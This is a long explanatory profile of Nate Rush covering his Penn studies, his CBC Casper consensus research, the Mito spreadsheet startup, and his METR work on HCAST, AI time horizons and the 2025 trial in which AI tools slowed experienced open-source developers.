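# Nate Rush: from software startup founder to METR researcher

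## What did Nate Rush do before joining METR?

Before joining METR, Nate Rush studied at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on blockchain protocols at the Ethereum Foundation and co-founded Mito, a company whose spreadsheet generates Python code. He is a software engineer and researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems. In 2025 he and his colleague Joel Becker led a randomized controlled trial in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. METR now lists him as its CTO.

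METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. On the podcast Latent Space, Becker explained that "model evaluation" covers both the capabilities of current and future AI models and their propensities, meaning what they will actually do with those capabilities. "Threat research" connects both to particular ways a model could do harm, to judge whether AI poses catastrophic risks to society. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides which cases get the treatment. If developers choose when to use an AI tool, they will tend to use it where they expect it to help, so a comparison of their times mixes the effect of the tool with differences between the tasks. If a coin toss before each task decides instead, then with enough tosses the two sets of tasks are alike on average in everything except the tool, and the experimenter can attribute a difference in time to it.

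### University of Pennsylvania

Most of what is public about Rush's education comes from a 2021 Talk Python interview with Mito's three founders, *Do Excel things, get notebook Python code with Mito*. Rush had been friends with the other two, twin brothers Aaron and Jake Diamond-Reivich, since middle school. All three went to Penn, and Aaron recalled that they studied "a mix of computer science and business" there.

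One founder said more specifically that he and Aaron "both got degrees in computer science and in the business school". The transcript does not label its speakers, but this is almost certainly Rush. The speaker mentions Aaron as someone else, the host addresses his next question to "Aaron and Nate", and Jake introduces himself only afterwards. Jake's degree also doesn't match the description, since Work at Startup's *Mito*, a recruiting page, lists it as finance at Wharton, Penn's business school. So Rush very likely has degrees in both computer science and business, though neither the interview nor METR's profile of him gives their titles or a graduation year.

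The same speaker described walking from the engineering school up to the business school as a return to "the dark ages", because students there did nearly everything in Excel. He also credited Excel with letting classmates finish projects that they could not yet have programmed. But he complained about group work, in which students uploaded one version of a workbook after another to a shared drive and texted each other to avoid editing at the same time.

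### The Ethereum Foundation and CBC Casper

Before Mito, Rush researched consensus algorithms at the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, according to his METR staff profile, *Nate Rush*.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central authority to settle disputes. Each block of transactions points back to an earlier one. Because messages arrive late and some participants cheat, two blocks may point back to the same one, splitting the chain into branches. A consensus algorithm is the set of rules the participants, called validators, use to pick one branch. It should be safe, meaning honest validators never settle on conflicting blocks, and live, meaning they keep settling on new ones. Classical designs guarantee both only while fewer than a third of the validators are faulty.

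"Correct-by-construction" (CBC) Casper, an approach that the Ethereum researcher Vlad Zamfir began, reverses the usual practice of designing a protocol and then proving it safe. *An Introduction to CBC Casper Consensus Protocols* defines the states that a protocol may be in and the permitted moves between them, then proves a single safety theorem for every protocol that fits the definition. The examples include a protocol for agreeing on a single bit and one for a whole blockchain. The paper is an introductory draft and does not completely describe a system that could be built.

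In *A CBC Casper Tutorial* (2018), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin used an example with five validators to show how a block becomes hard to overturn. At each fork, a validator follows the side that more validators backed in their latest messages. Suppose four of the five back one block, and each then sends a second message showing that it has seen the others do so. Each of the four now counts at least 4 to 1 for the block, and the rules forbid it to switch sides until two others have switched. More generally, if a fraction *p* of the validators complete both rounds, a rival block can draw at most 1 − *p* of the support within the rules, and it needs half. At least *p* − 1/2 of all validators must therefore break the rules to overturn the block, and they leave proof for which they can lose their deposits. In the example, *p* is 4/5, so at least three tenths of the five validators, which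 rounds up to two, must break the rules.

Two later papers credit "Introducing the Minimal CBC Casper Family of Consensus Protocols" (2018) to Vlad Zamfir, Nate Rush, Aditya Asgaonkar and Georgios Piliouras. One is *Highway* (Kane, Fackler and colleagues, 2021), which presents a protocol derived from CBC Casper. The other, *Formal Verification of Blockchain Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019), cites the draft in the CBC Casper repository, which Rush has pinned to his GitHub profile. Who wrote which part is unknown.

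METR doesn't give dates for the job. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that Ethereum's code repository for CBC Casper opened in February 2017 and last changed in April 2019, but Rush's employment may not match those dates. The paper shows he was in the field by 2018, and Mito's founding in 2020 gives a rough end point. He may have done the work as a student, after graduating, or both.

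Others soon examined the approach, and its safety held up better than its liveness. The security firm Trail of Bits checked it using TLA+, a language for modeling distributed systems, and published *Formal Analysis of the CBC Casper Consensus Algorithm with TLA+* (2019). The single-bit protocol appeared to work as intended while less than a third of the validators' total weight was faulty, but the firm complained that CBC Casper was under-specified. *Formalizing Correct-by-Construction Casper in Coq*, by Li, Serbanuta, Zamfir and colleagues, provides safety proofs that a computer can check.

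*Blockchain BFT Protocol for Complete Asynchronous Networks* (2020) argues that validators in CBC Casper may reach agreement without being able to tell, because ruling out every way faulty participants could still overturn it is computationally intractable in general. The paper also argues that CBC Casper cannot achieve liveness at all. Buterin had argued that it cannot get stuck, because once the network calms down, validators converge on one chain and in time produce an easily recognized pattern like the two rounds above. The dispute is partly about network conditions, since Buterin's argument assumes that the network eventually calms down.

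Ethereum's designers chose a different design. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (Qiao, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) describes an idealized version of the protocol proposed for Ethereum 2.0. It has the same fork-choice rule as Buterin's tutorial but gets its finality from a separate component, Casper FFG, a pairing Buterin had admitted was awkward. Rush's paper therefore contributed more to later research, including Highway, than to Ethereum itself.

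### Mito

According to Y Combinator's *Jobs at Mito*, the company was founded in 2020 and went through the startup accelerator's summer batch that year. Its first product, Saga, grew out of the trouble with group work at Penn. Saga applied the commands of Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of source code, to other kinds of file, so that two people could edit copies of an Excel workbook and then merge them. Its makers warned that the early software was sure to have security holes and told users to use it only on files they fully trusted. The founders pitched what they called a GitHub for Excel mainly to investment bankers and private equity firms, but later decided that they could help more elsewhere. The company kept the Saga name in its email address.

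Jake told Talk Python that the three then asked what was worst about spreadsheets, and settled on slowness, trouble with large datasets, and the difficulty of repeating an analysis. Python handled all of these well for people who could write it. Their new plan was to put a spreadsheet on top of Python, inside a Jupyter notebook, a document that holds code, results and text together. When the user edits the spreadsheet, Mito writes the matching code in the cell below, mostly with pandas, the standard Python library for tables of data.

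A pivot table, which groups rows and summarizes each group, shows what this amounts to. Take a table named `sales` with three rows: 120 dollars in New York, 80 dollars in New York and 150 dollars in California. The user opens the pivot menu, picks `state` for the rows and `amount` for the values, and asks for the sum. The spreadsheet now shows 150 for California and 200 for New York. The code would look roughly like this (an illustration, and not a copy of Mito's output):

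```python
# Pivot sales by state, then reset the index
sales_by_state = sales.pivot_table(
    index="state", values="amount", aggfunc="sum"
).reset_index()
```

The next month, the user loads a new file and runs the same lines again without clicking. Mito describes an early user at a pharmaceutical company whose weekly pivot tables took 15 minutes in Excel and updated in seconds after he moved them to Mito.

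The spreadsheet in the browser sends each edit as a message to a Python program, which changes the data and returns the new table together with the code. Rush put much of his effort into these parts. According to a co-founder, he rebuilt the whole grid from scratch when an off-the-shelf one could not handle very large tables. Speaking for the team on code quality, Rush explained that if a user adds a column and immediately renames it, a naive program writes two steps, but Mito would soon write only one, adding the column under its final name. He wanted the code to be clean enough for users to learn from and edit.

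Many tools for non-programmers hide the code entirely. The founders had experienced a similar problem with their payment provider, Stripe, whose dashboards gave them figures for their own business without showing how it had calculated them, and they were never sure what the numbers meant. When the code is visible, an analyst can check what a pivot table does or hand the work to a developer. Visible code also makes users less dependent on Mito. Its charts in 2021 were basic, but they came as code for Plotly, an open charting library, so users could change the colors or titles by hand. Someone who no longer wanted Mito could delete it from the notebook and, in many cases, keep the code.

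The 2021 version of the spreadsheet covered only part of pandas, ran only in JupyterLab, and could lose track of an analysis that was replayed after the user edited the generated code. Rush's main complaint was installation. He said that when new users failed, it was usually because they couldn't install the spreadsheet, and seldom because they didn't understand it.

In the same interview, a year before ChatGPT came out, Rush remarked that machines writing code was "all the rage", but distinguished Mito from systems that work from a written prompt. Mito translated specific edits, so it didn't have to guess what the user meant. That changed with Mito AI, which launched in June 2023 according to *The makers behind Mito* on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software. In a comment on the site, Rush wrote that language models "were not even on our radar" when the team began. He has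 said little in public about how the team came to use them, though they suited a product that already turned users' clicks into pandas code and showed the result beside it. With a language model, users could also type what they wanted. The company later began describing itself as "Cursor for data analysis", after the AI code editor.

According to an unsigned post on Mito's site about spending three years on a spreadsheet, the team still had only three people and had built about 70 of Excel's more than 450 functions. Users expected Mito to behave exactly like Excel, and they did even simple jobs in different ways. To combine new data with a master file and label the rows, some used lookup formulas, some sorted and pasted, and some wrote macros. The writer's answer was to focus on a few uses, hire, and put "developer velocity" above all else, through automated tests, better scripts and even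 faster typing. Any of the three could have written the post, so this interest in developer speed can't be confidently linked to Rush's later work at METR.

Sources give different titles for Rush at Mito. METR calls him "founder/CEO", but he called himself "Mito's CTO" in his author profile on the company's blog. Product Hunt lists him as a co-founder, while Y Combinator lists only the Diamond-Reivich brothers as founders. He may have been CEO and CTO at different times, since neither METR's page nor the blog profile is dated. "Co-founder" is the safe description, because Talk Python introduced him and the two brothers that way in a 2021 interview. In that interview, he described doing the kind of work a CTO does.

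### Mito's productivity study

Mito also tried to measure how much time its product saved people who write code, the kind of question Rush later studied at METR. Mito published the study about three years after launching the product and named no author, so it is unknown whether Rush helped design the study.

The participants had used Mito for at least a month, rated their own understanding of it as excellent, and had built at least one automation for their work. Each wrote the same script twice, once in a plain Jupyter notebook and once in a notebook with Mito, in random order. The task was adapted from a popular exercise on the data science site Kaggle. Participants followed step-by-step instructions to import files, clean and merge the tables, calculate new figures, and finally make pivot tables and graphs. They took an average of 64 minutes without Mito and 14 minutes with it.

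Mito advertised this as a 400% increase in speed, which is somewhat generous. Going from 64 minutes to 14 means people worked about 4.6 times as fast, an increase of roughly 360%. A 400% increase would mean working five times as fast and finishing in just under 13 minutes. People saved 50 of the 64 minutes, or 78%.

The company acknowledged some of the limits. It called its choice of participants the "best case scenario" for Mito, warned new users not to expect the same gains, and noted that Mito could handle the task from start to finish. It did not discuss another way the selection may matter. People who take up a tool because they struggle with pandas syntax, and then let the tool write that syntax for a month or more, are probably slow without it, which may account for some of the 64 minutes.

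Practice could also have affected the results, because anyone who does a task twice knows the steps the second time. Randomizing the order helps, but it doesn't guarantee an even split in a small group. Suppose the second attempt is 10 minutes faster regardless of the tool. If half the participants use Mito second, both averages fall by 5 minutes and the gap between them doesn't change. If three quarters happen to use Mito second, its average falls by 7.5 minutes and the other by 2.5, which adds 5 minutes to the apparent saving. That error is far too small to explain a gap of 50 minutes.

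A bigger problem is that Mito gave no sample size or range of times. The averages could come from five people or fifty, and one very slow attempt could have raised the average of 64. The company also didn't report whether the two scripts were equally good. A large time saving is still quite believable for experienced users on a task that suits the tool, but it is a poor guide to an analyst's ordinary week, where nobody supplies the steps in advance.

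## How did Rush come to METR, and with whom did Rush work there?

Rush was working with METR by March 2025, when it released two papers he co-wrote on measuring what AI systems can do. He does not seem to have said publicly when or why he left Mito. He was probably still there in mid-2023, since he wrote as one of Mito's makers about its turn to language models, which came with Mito AI that June. One of the METR papers draws on more than 2,500 hours of people working on timed tasks. Research on that scale takes months, so he probably joined METR some time before the papers came out.

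METR's profile of Rush gives no date or reason for the move. It credits him with Python tools "deployed at the largest banks in the US" and says he "loves code that makes a real-world impact". In June 2026 METR still listed his title as "Member of Technical Staff", so he seems to have joined as an engineer and researcher and become CTO later.

### HCAST

HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, is a set of problems that METR gives to both skilled people and AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and continue working. Each task has written instructions, starting files and a program that scores the answer. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning.

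The other March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), used 97 HCAST tasks and describes several. The easiest, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, take a person about a minute. In a 56-minute task, the person works out from example files how one data format turns into another, then writes a Python script to do the conversion. In an eight-hour task, the person must make a trading simulator run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

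"Human-calibrated" refers to the timings. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and had them work in the same computer environment as the agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the ordinary average is 75 minutes, but the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60. David Rein, the first-named author of HCAST, told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that using the geometric mean keeps a few very slow people from dominating the estimate.

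Rein's reasons for concentrating on software were that METR worries most about risks that depend on skill in areas like cybersecurity and AI research, that AI companies work hardest on these areas, and that a program can check the answers. He accepted that this choice can make AI look more capable than it is at other kinds of work.

The timings have weaknesses too. Researchers had to estimate the length of 21 of the 97 tasks themselves. The method also ignores failed attempts. If five people try a hard task and only the two quickest finish, its official length is based on those two and comes out too short, so a model that solves it gets too little credit. Kwa and colleagues thought this bias was largest for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

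Rush's part in HCAST is unclear. He is seventeenth of 22 authors, but most of the list is alphabetical, so his position means little. The time-horizon paper is slightly more informative. Its title page divides 26 authors into three groups, and Rush is in the first, which is alphabetical after the two leaders, Thomas Kwa and Ben West. This suggests that he did more than most of the 14 people in the second group, though it doesn't show which code, data or analysis was his.

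### How the time horizon works

An ordinary AI benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it, so researchers then need a new benchmark, whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Kwa, West and their colleagues wanted a single scale that would work for many years of progress. Joel Becker, another of the authors, told Latent Space that the idea goes back to a 2023 internal METR presentation, which included a graph of scattered points rising over time with a vague label like "dangerous capabilities" on the vertical axis. METR eventually chose the time a task takes a human as the measure for that axis.

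HCAST alone was not enough for this, because GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models in the study, failed every task longer than a minute. The team wrote 66 tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. For harder tasks, it added seven eight-hour problems from RE-Bench, METR's earlier set of machine learning research tasks. Each model tried each task about eight times, and the team counted every attempt as a success or failure.

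It then fitted a curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task and *p* is the model's chance of success. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 50%. Its input is zero when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Under this formula, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*) to the power β.

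Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes out of 60 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 48 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 40 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each time the length doubles, the odds halve, so β is 1. The table has no one-hour tasks, but the curve reaches even odds at one hour, so the model's time horizon is one hour. Real results are less regular, and the fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that match them best.

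These numbers are close to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 paper. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, so a model with a one-hour 50% horizon is far from reliable on one-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. Becker said that people often mistake it for the length of time a model can work on its own, but a model might finish a one-hour task in five minutes. The horizon also depends on which humans METR times. When the team gave outside contractors several real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One issue involved only adding simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer took about five minutes and a contractor took 93, while the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. The models'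 results fit the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. The horizon therefore compares AI with a skilled person who is new to the code, whereas the developers in the 2025 trial worked on projects they knew well.

### From one hour to 27

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and by March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. The team estimated that the horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. A revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), added OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes and put the doubling time at 207 days.

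Both versions noted that progress might have sped up since 2024, but included too few recent models to confirm it. Becker favored the seven-month trend, but later told Latent Space that Claude Opus 4.5 had in some way falsified it, because the model better fit a doubling time of about four months.

By early 2026 METR was running short of hard tasks. Its January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five of them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the resulting time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

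METR has since added longer tasks. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the earlier rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to only about seven hours. Barnes is among the contributors to the update, but Rush is not.

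The 2025 paper also estimated when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The long-run trend gave a date between late 2028 and early 2031, while the faster trend since 2024 gave a 50% chance that it would happen in 2027 or early 2028. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 more doublings, which at the current pace means around September 2027. This extrapolation is crude, partly because the newest tasks differ from those in the original set, but the faster trend has been more accurate so far.

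However, equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably made progress look faster than it was around the time of GPT-4, whose horizon was in that range. It can't explain much of the growth since, because the best models passed 30 minutes before March 2025 and the relationship is close to a straight line outside that range.

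It is harder to tell how far the results carry over to less tidy work. In 2025 the team scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a need to coordinate in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved about as fast on both. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR staff found useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model could do three or four days of a researcher's job.

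### Barnes, Rein and Becker

Three of Rush's co-authors on both papers, Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes, David Rein and Joel Becker, also worked with him on the 2025 trial.

Barnes founded METR and runs it as CEO. According to METR's staff profile *Beth Barnes*, she previously worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, and at OpenAI she helped set safety targets and tested code-writing models for misalignment before their release. Filan (2024) introduced her as METR's co-founder and head of research in the July 2024 *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, so sources differ on whether she founded it alone.

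Before HCAST, Rein worked on GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level. He told Filan in September 2025 that models had nearly mastered it and could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems, but still often failed at slightly complicated errands. This is partly why he finds task length interesting. He speculated that, among people who already have the right expertise, the time a task takes may indicate how many steps it needs, and so something about a model's ability to act on its own.

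Becker is an economist by training, and METR's page *Joel Becker* says his job is to work on evaluation methods. According to his biography on the conference site AI Engineer, he studied economics and econometrics at Bristol, held a research fellowship at Harvard and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and did graduate research at New York University. The biography also credits him with contributing to the human timings and data collection for the time-horizon paper. He is the founder and CEO of Qally's, and held that post alongside his METR job in March 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar page, *Reconciling Impressive AI Benchmark Performance with Limited Developer Productivity Impacts* (2026). AI Engineer now describes him as "formerly" at METR, but it is unclear when, or whether, he left.

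## What did the trial led by Rush and Joel Becker find?

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe the trial in full in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

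Rush's part in this work is much clearer than his part in HCAST or the time-horizon paper. According to a note on contributions, Becker and Rush designed, implemented and led the project as equal first authors. Barnes gave feedback and guidance, and Rein contributed substantially to the writing and framing.

### How the trial worked

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI made programmers faster, but they showed little about ordinary work. In one, developers with AI wrote a very basic web server 56% faster. That is a small, self-contained task, and similar code is probably common in language models' training data. Other studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, for example if AI writes wordier code or developers split one change into several.

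Becker and Rush wanted real tasks, defined in advance. They searched their professional networks, Reddit and GitHub for regular contributors to large open-source projects. Of the 51 people who filled out a first survey, 16 were included in the results. METR dropped three others, two because their projects had paused development and one for widespread cheating. The 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

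Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work that the project needed, ideally split into tasks of two hours or less. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. If AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI.

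One task came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned an extra sentence for each exclamation mark after the first. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. They also recorded their screens so the researchers could check those reports. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by recording length and 24% measured by the developers' reports. Developers were paid by the hour, at the same rate with and without AI. This gave them no reason to hurry, but a bonus for speed might have tempted them to lower their standards.

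METR's trial had 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The developers did each task only once, whereas the participants in Mito's own productivity study wrote the same script twice.

### The size of the slowdown

The trial measured the change in completion time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saves time. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

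| | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

Rush had been more optimistic than any of these groups. Before the study, he wrote down that he expected "a 2x speed up, somewhat obviously", according to Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025). At that speed, the 100-minute task would take 50 minutes.

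The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, or from 102 to 139 minutes on a task that would otherwise take 100. The data are therefore consistent with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. An alternative method, which accounts for chance in both which developers took part and their tasks, gives a somewhat wider interval. This matters because the lower limit is already close to zero. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger, because even the lower limit is far from the 20% saving they thought they had made.

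A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%. By chance, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks on the AI side. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and Rush corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F*

Here *T* is the time the task took, *F* is the developer's forecast without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The regression in effect compares tasks with equal forecasts. The slowdown is *e* to the power β, minus 1, so a 19% slowdown means β is about 0.17. The difference in difficulty explains most of the drop from 34%. The AI tasks were forecast to take about 9% longer, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives roughly 1.23, a slowdown of 23%. The rest of the drop probably comes from the logarithms, which keep a few very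 long tasks from dominating the result.

The correction relies on the developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take. The developers were very wrong about AI, but they were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the biggest time savings.

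### Possible causes

The slowdown is puzzling because developers could always stop using AI if they noticed it was wasting their time. Becker and Rush's explanation is that the developers didn't notice, and so kept using AI where it didn't help. This over-optimism is one of five causes the researchers considered likely, out of 21 they examined.

The other four concern the setting. These developers knew their code very well, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that builds up over years on a project, such as why an odd line has to stay to support older data.

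Rush told Fortune that even when AI output was generally useful, developers "have to spend a lot of time cleaning up the resulting code" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*). In the screen recordings, when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more, while they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up.

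Philipp Burckhardt, one of the participants, wrote in a blog post that Rogelberg quotes that he liked to believe his productivity hadn't suffered. But he thought AI might have helped less than he expected or "maybe even hampered my efforts".

Ten more possible causes remain unclear. One is that AI may have led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use it, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance, and the slowdown was smaller among developers who said their tasks had grown. Another is that people may accept a slower method because it is less tiring. Becker favored this explanation when he spoke to Reuters, and it would help explain why 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, as Becker and Rush did.

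The remaining six causes look unlikely. Cheating, for example, was rare: developers used AI in 3 of the 54 labeled recordings where it was not allowed. About a ninth of the tasks never got a final review, so the researchers had to estimate how long the resulting changes would have taken. Under extreme assumptions, adding an hour to these tasks in one group and nothing in the other, the slowdown was still between 14% and 23%.

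This sorting is much less certain than the main result. It relies on interviews and comparisons within small groups, and Becker and Rush call it speculative.

### Mito's part in the trial

Mito's code repository was one of the projects in the trial. According to the appendix, a single developer completed 24 tasks there, 13 with AI allowed and 11 without. That developer was very likely Aaron Diamond-Reivich, Rush's co-founder, whom the paper thanks among the participants. The paper says that some participants came from the researchers' professional networks, but it doesn't mention that Rush co-founded Mito, which would have been useful to readers.

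Mito is also slightly unusual. The appendix lists its repository as three years old with 10 contributors, while the average project was about ten years old and had 710.

Becker and Rush give no estimate of the slowdown without Mito, but a rough one is possible. Mito's tasks make up just under 10% of the total, and on the regression's logarithmic scale the overall effect is roughly an average across tasks. If AI made no difference to the Mito tasks, the slowdown on the others would be about 21%. If AI made the Mito tasks take 50% longer, the slowdown on the others would be about 16%. Mito could account for the whole slowdown only if its tasks took almost six times as long with AI.

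So the finding doesn't depend on Mito, although removing 24 tasks could push the lower end of the confidence interval below zero. There is also no obvious reason a personal tie would favor a slowdown, since Rush expected AI to double developers' speed and Mito sells an AI product.

### Rush's replies to critics

Rush answered many readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where he posts as narush. He addressed critiques there, including one by the computer scientist Ben Recht, whose main worry was the order of the tasks. Developers knew which tasks allowed AI and could do the tasks in any order. If they did the ones without AI first, while they were fresh, the AI tasks would take longer for reasons unrelated to AI. Rush agreed that this was possible but had no evidence either way.

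In *Are developers finally out of a job*, Recht (2025) also asked METR to skip the robustness checks and release a simple table of developers, conditions and times. Rush agreed and said that METR planned to publish something close to this. With such a table, anyone could rerun the analysis.

The programmer Simon Willison raised a different objection. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before, and Willison suggested in a blog post that the trial had mainly measured their work while they were still learning it. He pointed out that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had become faster.

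Rush replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools, so a learning curve couldn't explain why this trial's result was different. Over 90% of the participants had already used language models, and most knew VSCode, the editor Cursor is based on. The expert forecasters also knew how experienced the developers were and still predicted large time savings. He added that testing very experienced AI users might be misleading, because AI might look better only because they had become worse at programming without it. But he conceded that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial couldn't measure their effect.

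His first point is weaker than it looks because several of the earlier studies used simple, artificial tasks. Getting a basic web server out of a model may take far less skill than getting a good change to a million-line codebase with unfamiliar conventions. The expert forecasters didn't expect a steep learning curve, but they were wrong about the result and could have been wrong about this too.

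The trial's own data are more helpful, at least on basic skills. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. A statistical adviser to METR, commenting on the LessWrong post *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, said that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor at the end of the trial. But the developers misjudged how much AI helped them, so their ratings of their own skill may also be unreliable.

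Becker and Rush also found that the slowdown didn't fade with practice, which they checked by excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did. But developers did only 8.5 AI tasks each on average, so excluding all eight leaves just 29 of the 136 AI tasks, from nine developers.

There is almost no evidence about developers with long experience. After the paper appeared, a second developer, who had slowed down in the trial, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours beforehand. Adding him to the over-50-hours group changes its result from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. Quentin Anthony, an early adopter of AI coding tools who trains AI models, did get faster, as he discussed on the podcast covered in *Unpacking METR findings*. A few cases like these can't show whether expertise makes the difference. Willison's theory therefore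 looks doubtful for the first few dozen hours of experience and remains open beyond that.

More broadly, Rush complained that readers of a surprising result are tempted to settle on one cause they like. He thought several were at work. Willison agreed, but still favored one explanation, the developers' deep knowledge of their own code.

### How far the result applies

The slowdown applies to experienced developers working on large projects they know well, with the tools of early 2025. Becker and Rush warn that it doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, and say their findings are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The result also doesn't rule out gains for these same developers from better models or better ways of using them. Becker and Rush already had early signs that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to some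 of these projects, though the agents left out tests and documentation that the projects required.

This also helps reconcile the slowdown with METR's estimate that the same model had a time horizon of about an hour. A program that scores a benchmark task checks whether the code works, while a maintainer also cares whether it fits the project.

Another limit is that people who relied heavily on AI may have declined to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks. None said so during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he probably wouldn't join another such study for this reason. The problem later became serious enough to make METR's follow-up data unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

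METR worried in advance that people would overgeneralize from the trial. In a post about how it communicated the results, METR said it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than a slowdown. It thought about titling the main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but decided that this would play down an effect it had measured. The final title mentioned the slowdown, and the team added as many qualifications as it could.

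When a blogger wrote that AI slows down open-source developers, Rush suggested "Early-2025 AI slows down experienced open-source developers" instead, and admitted that it was less catchy.

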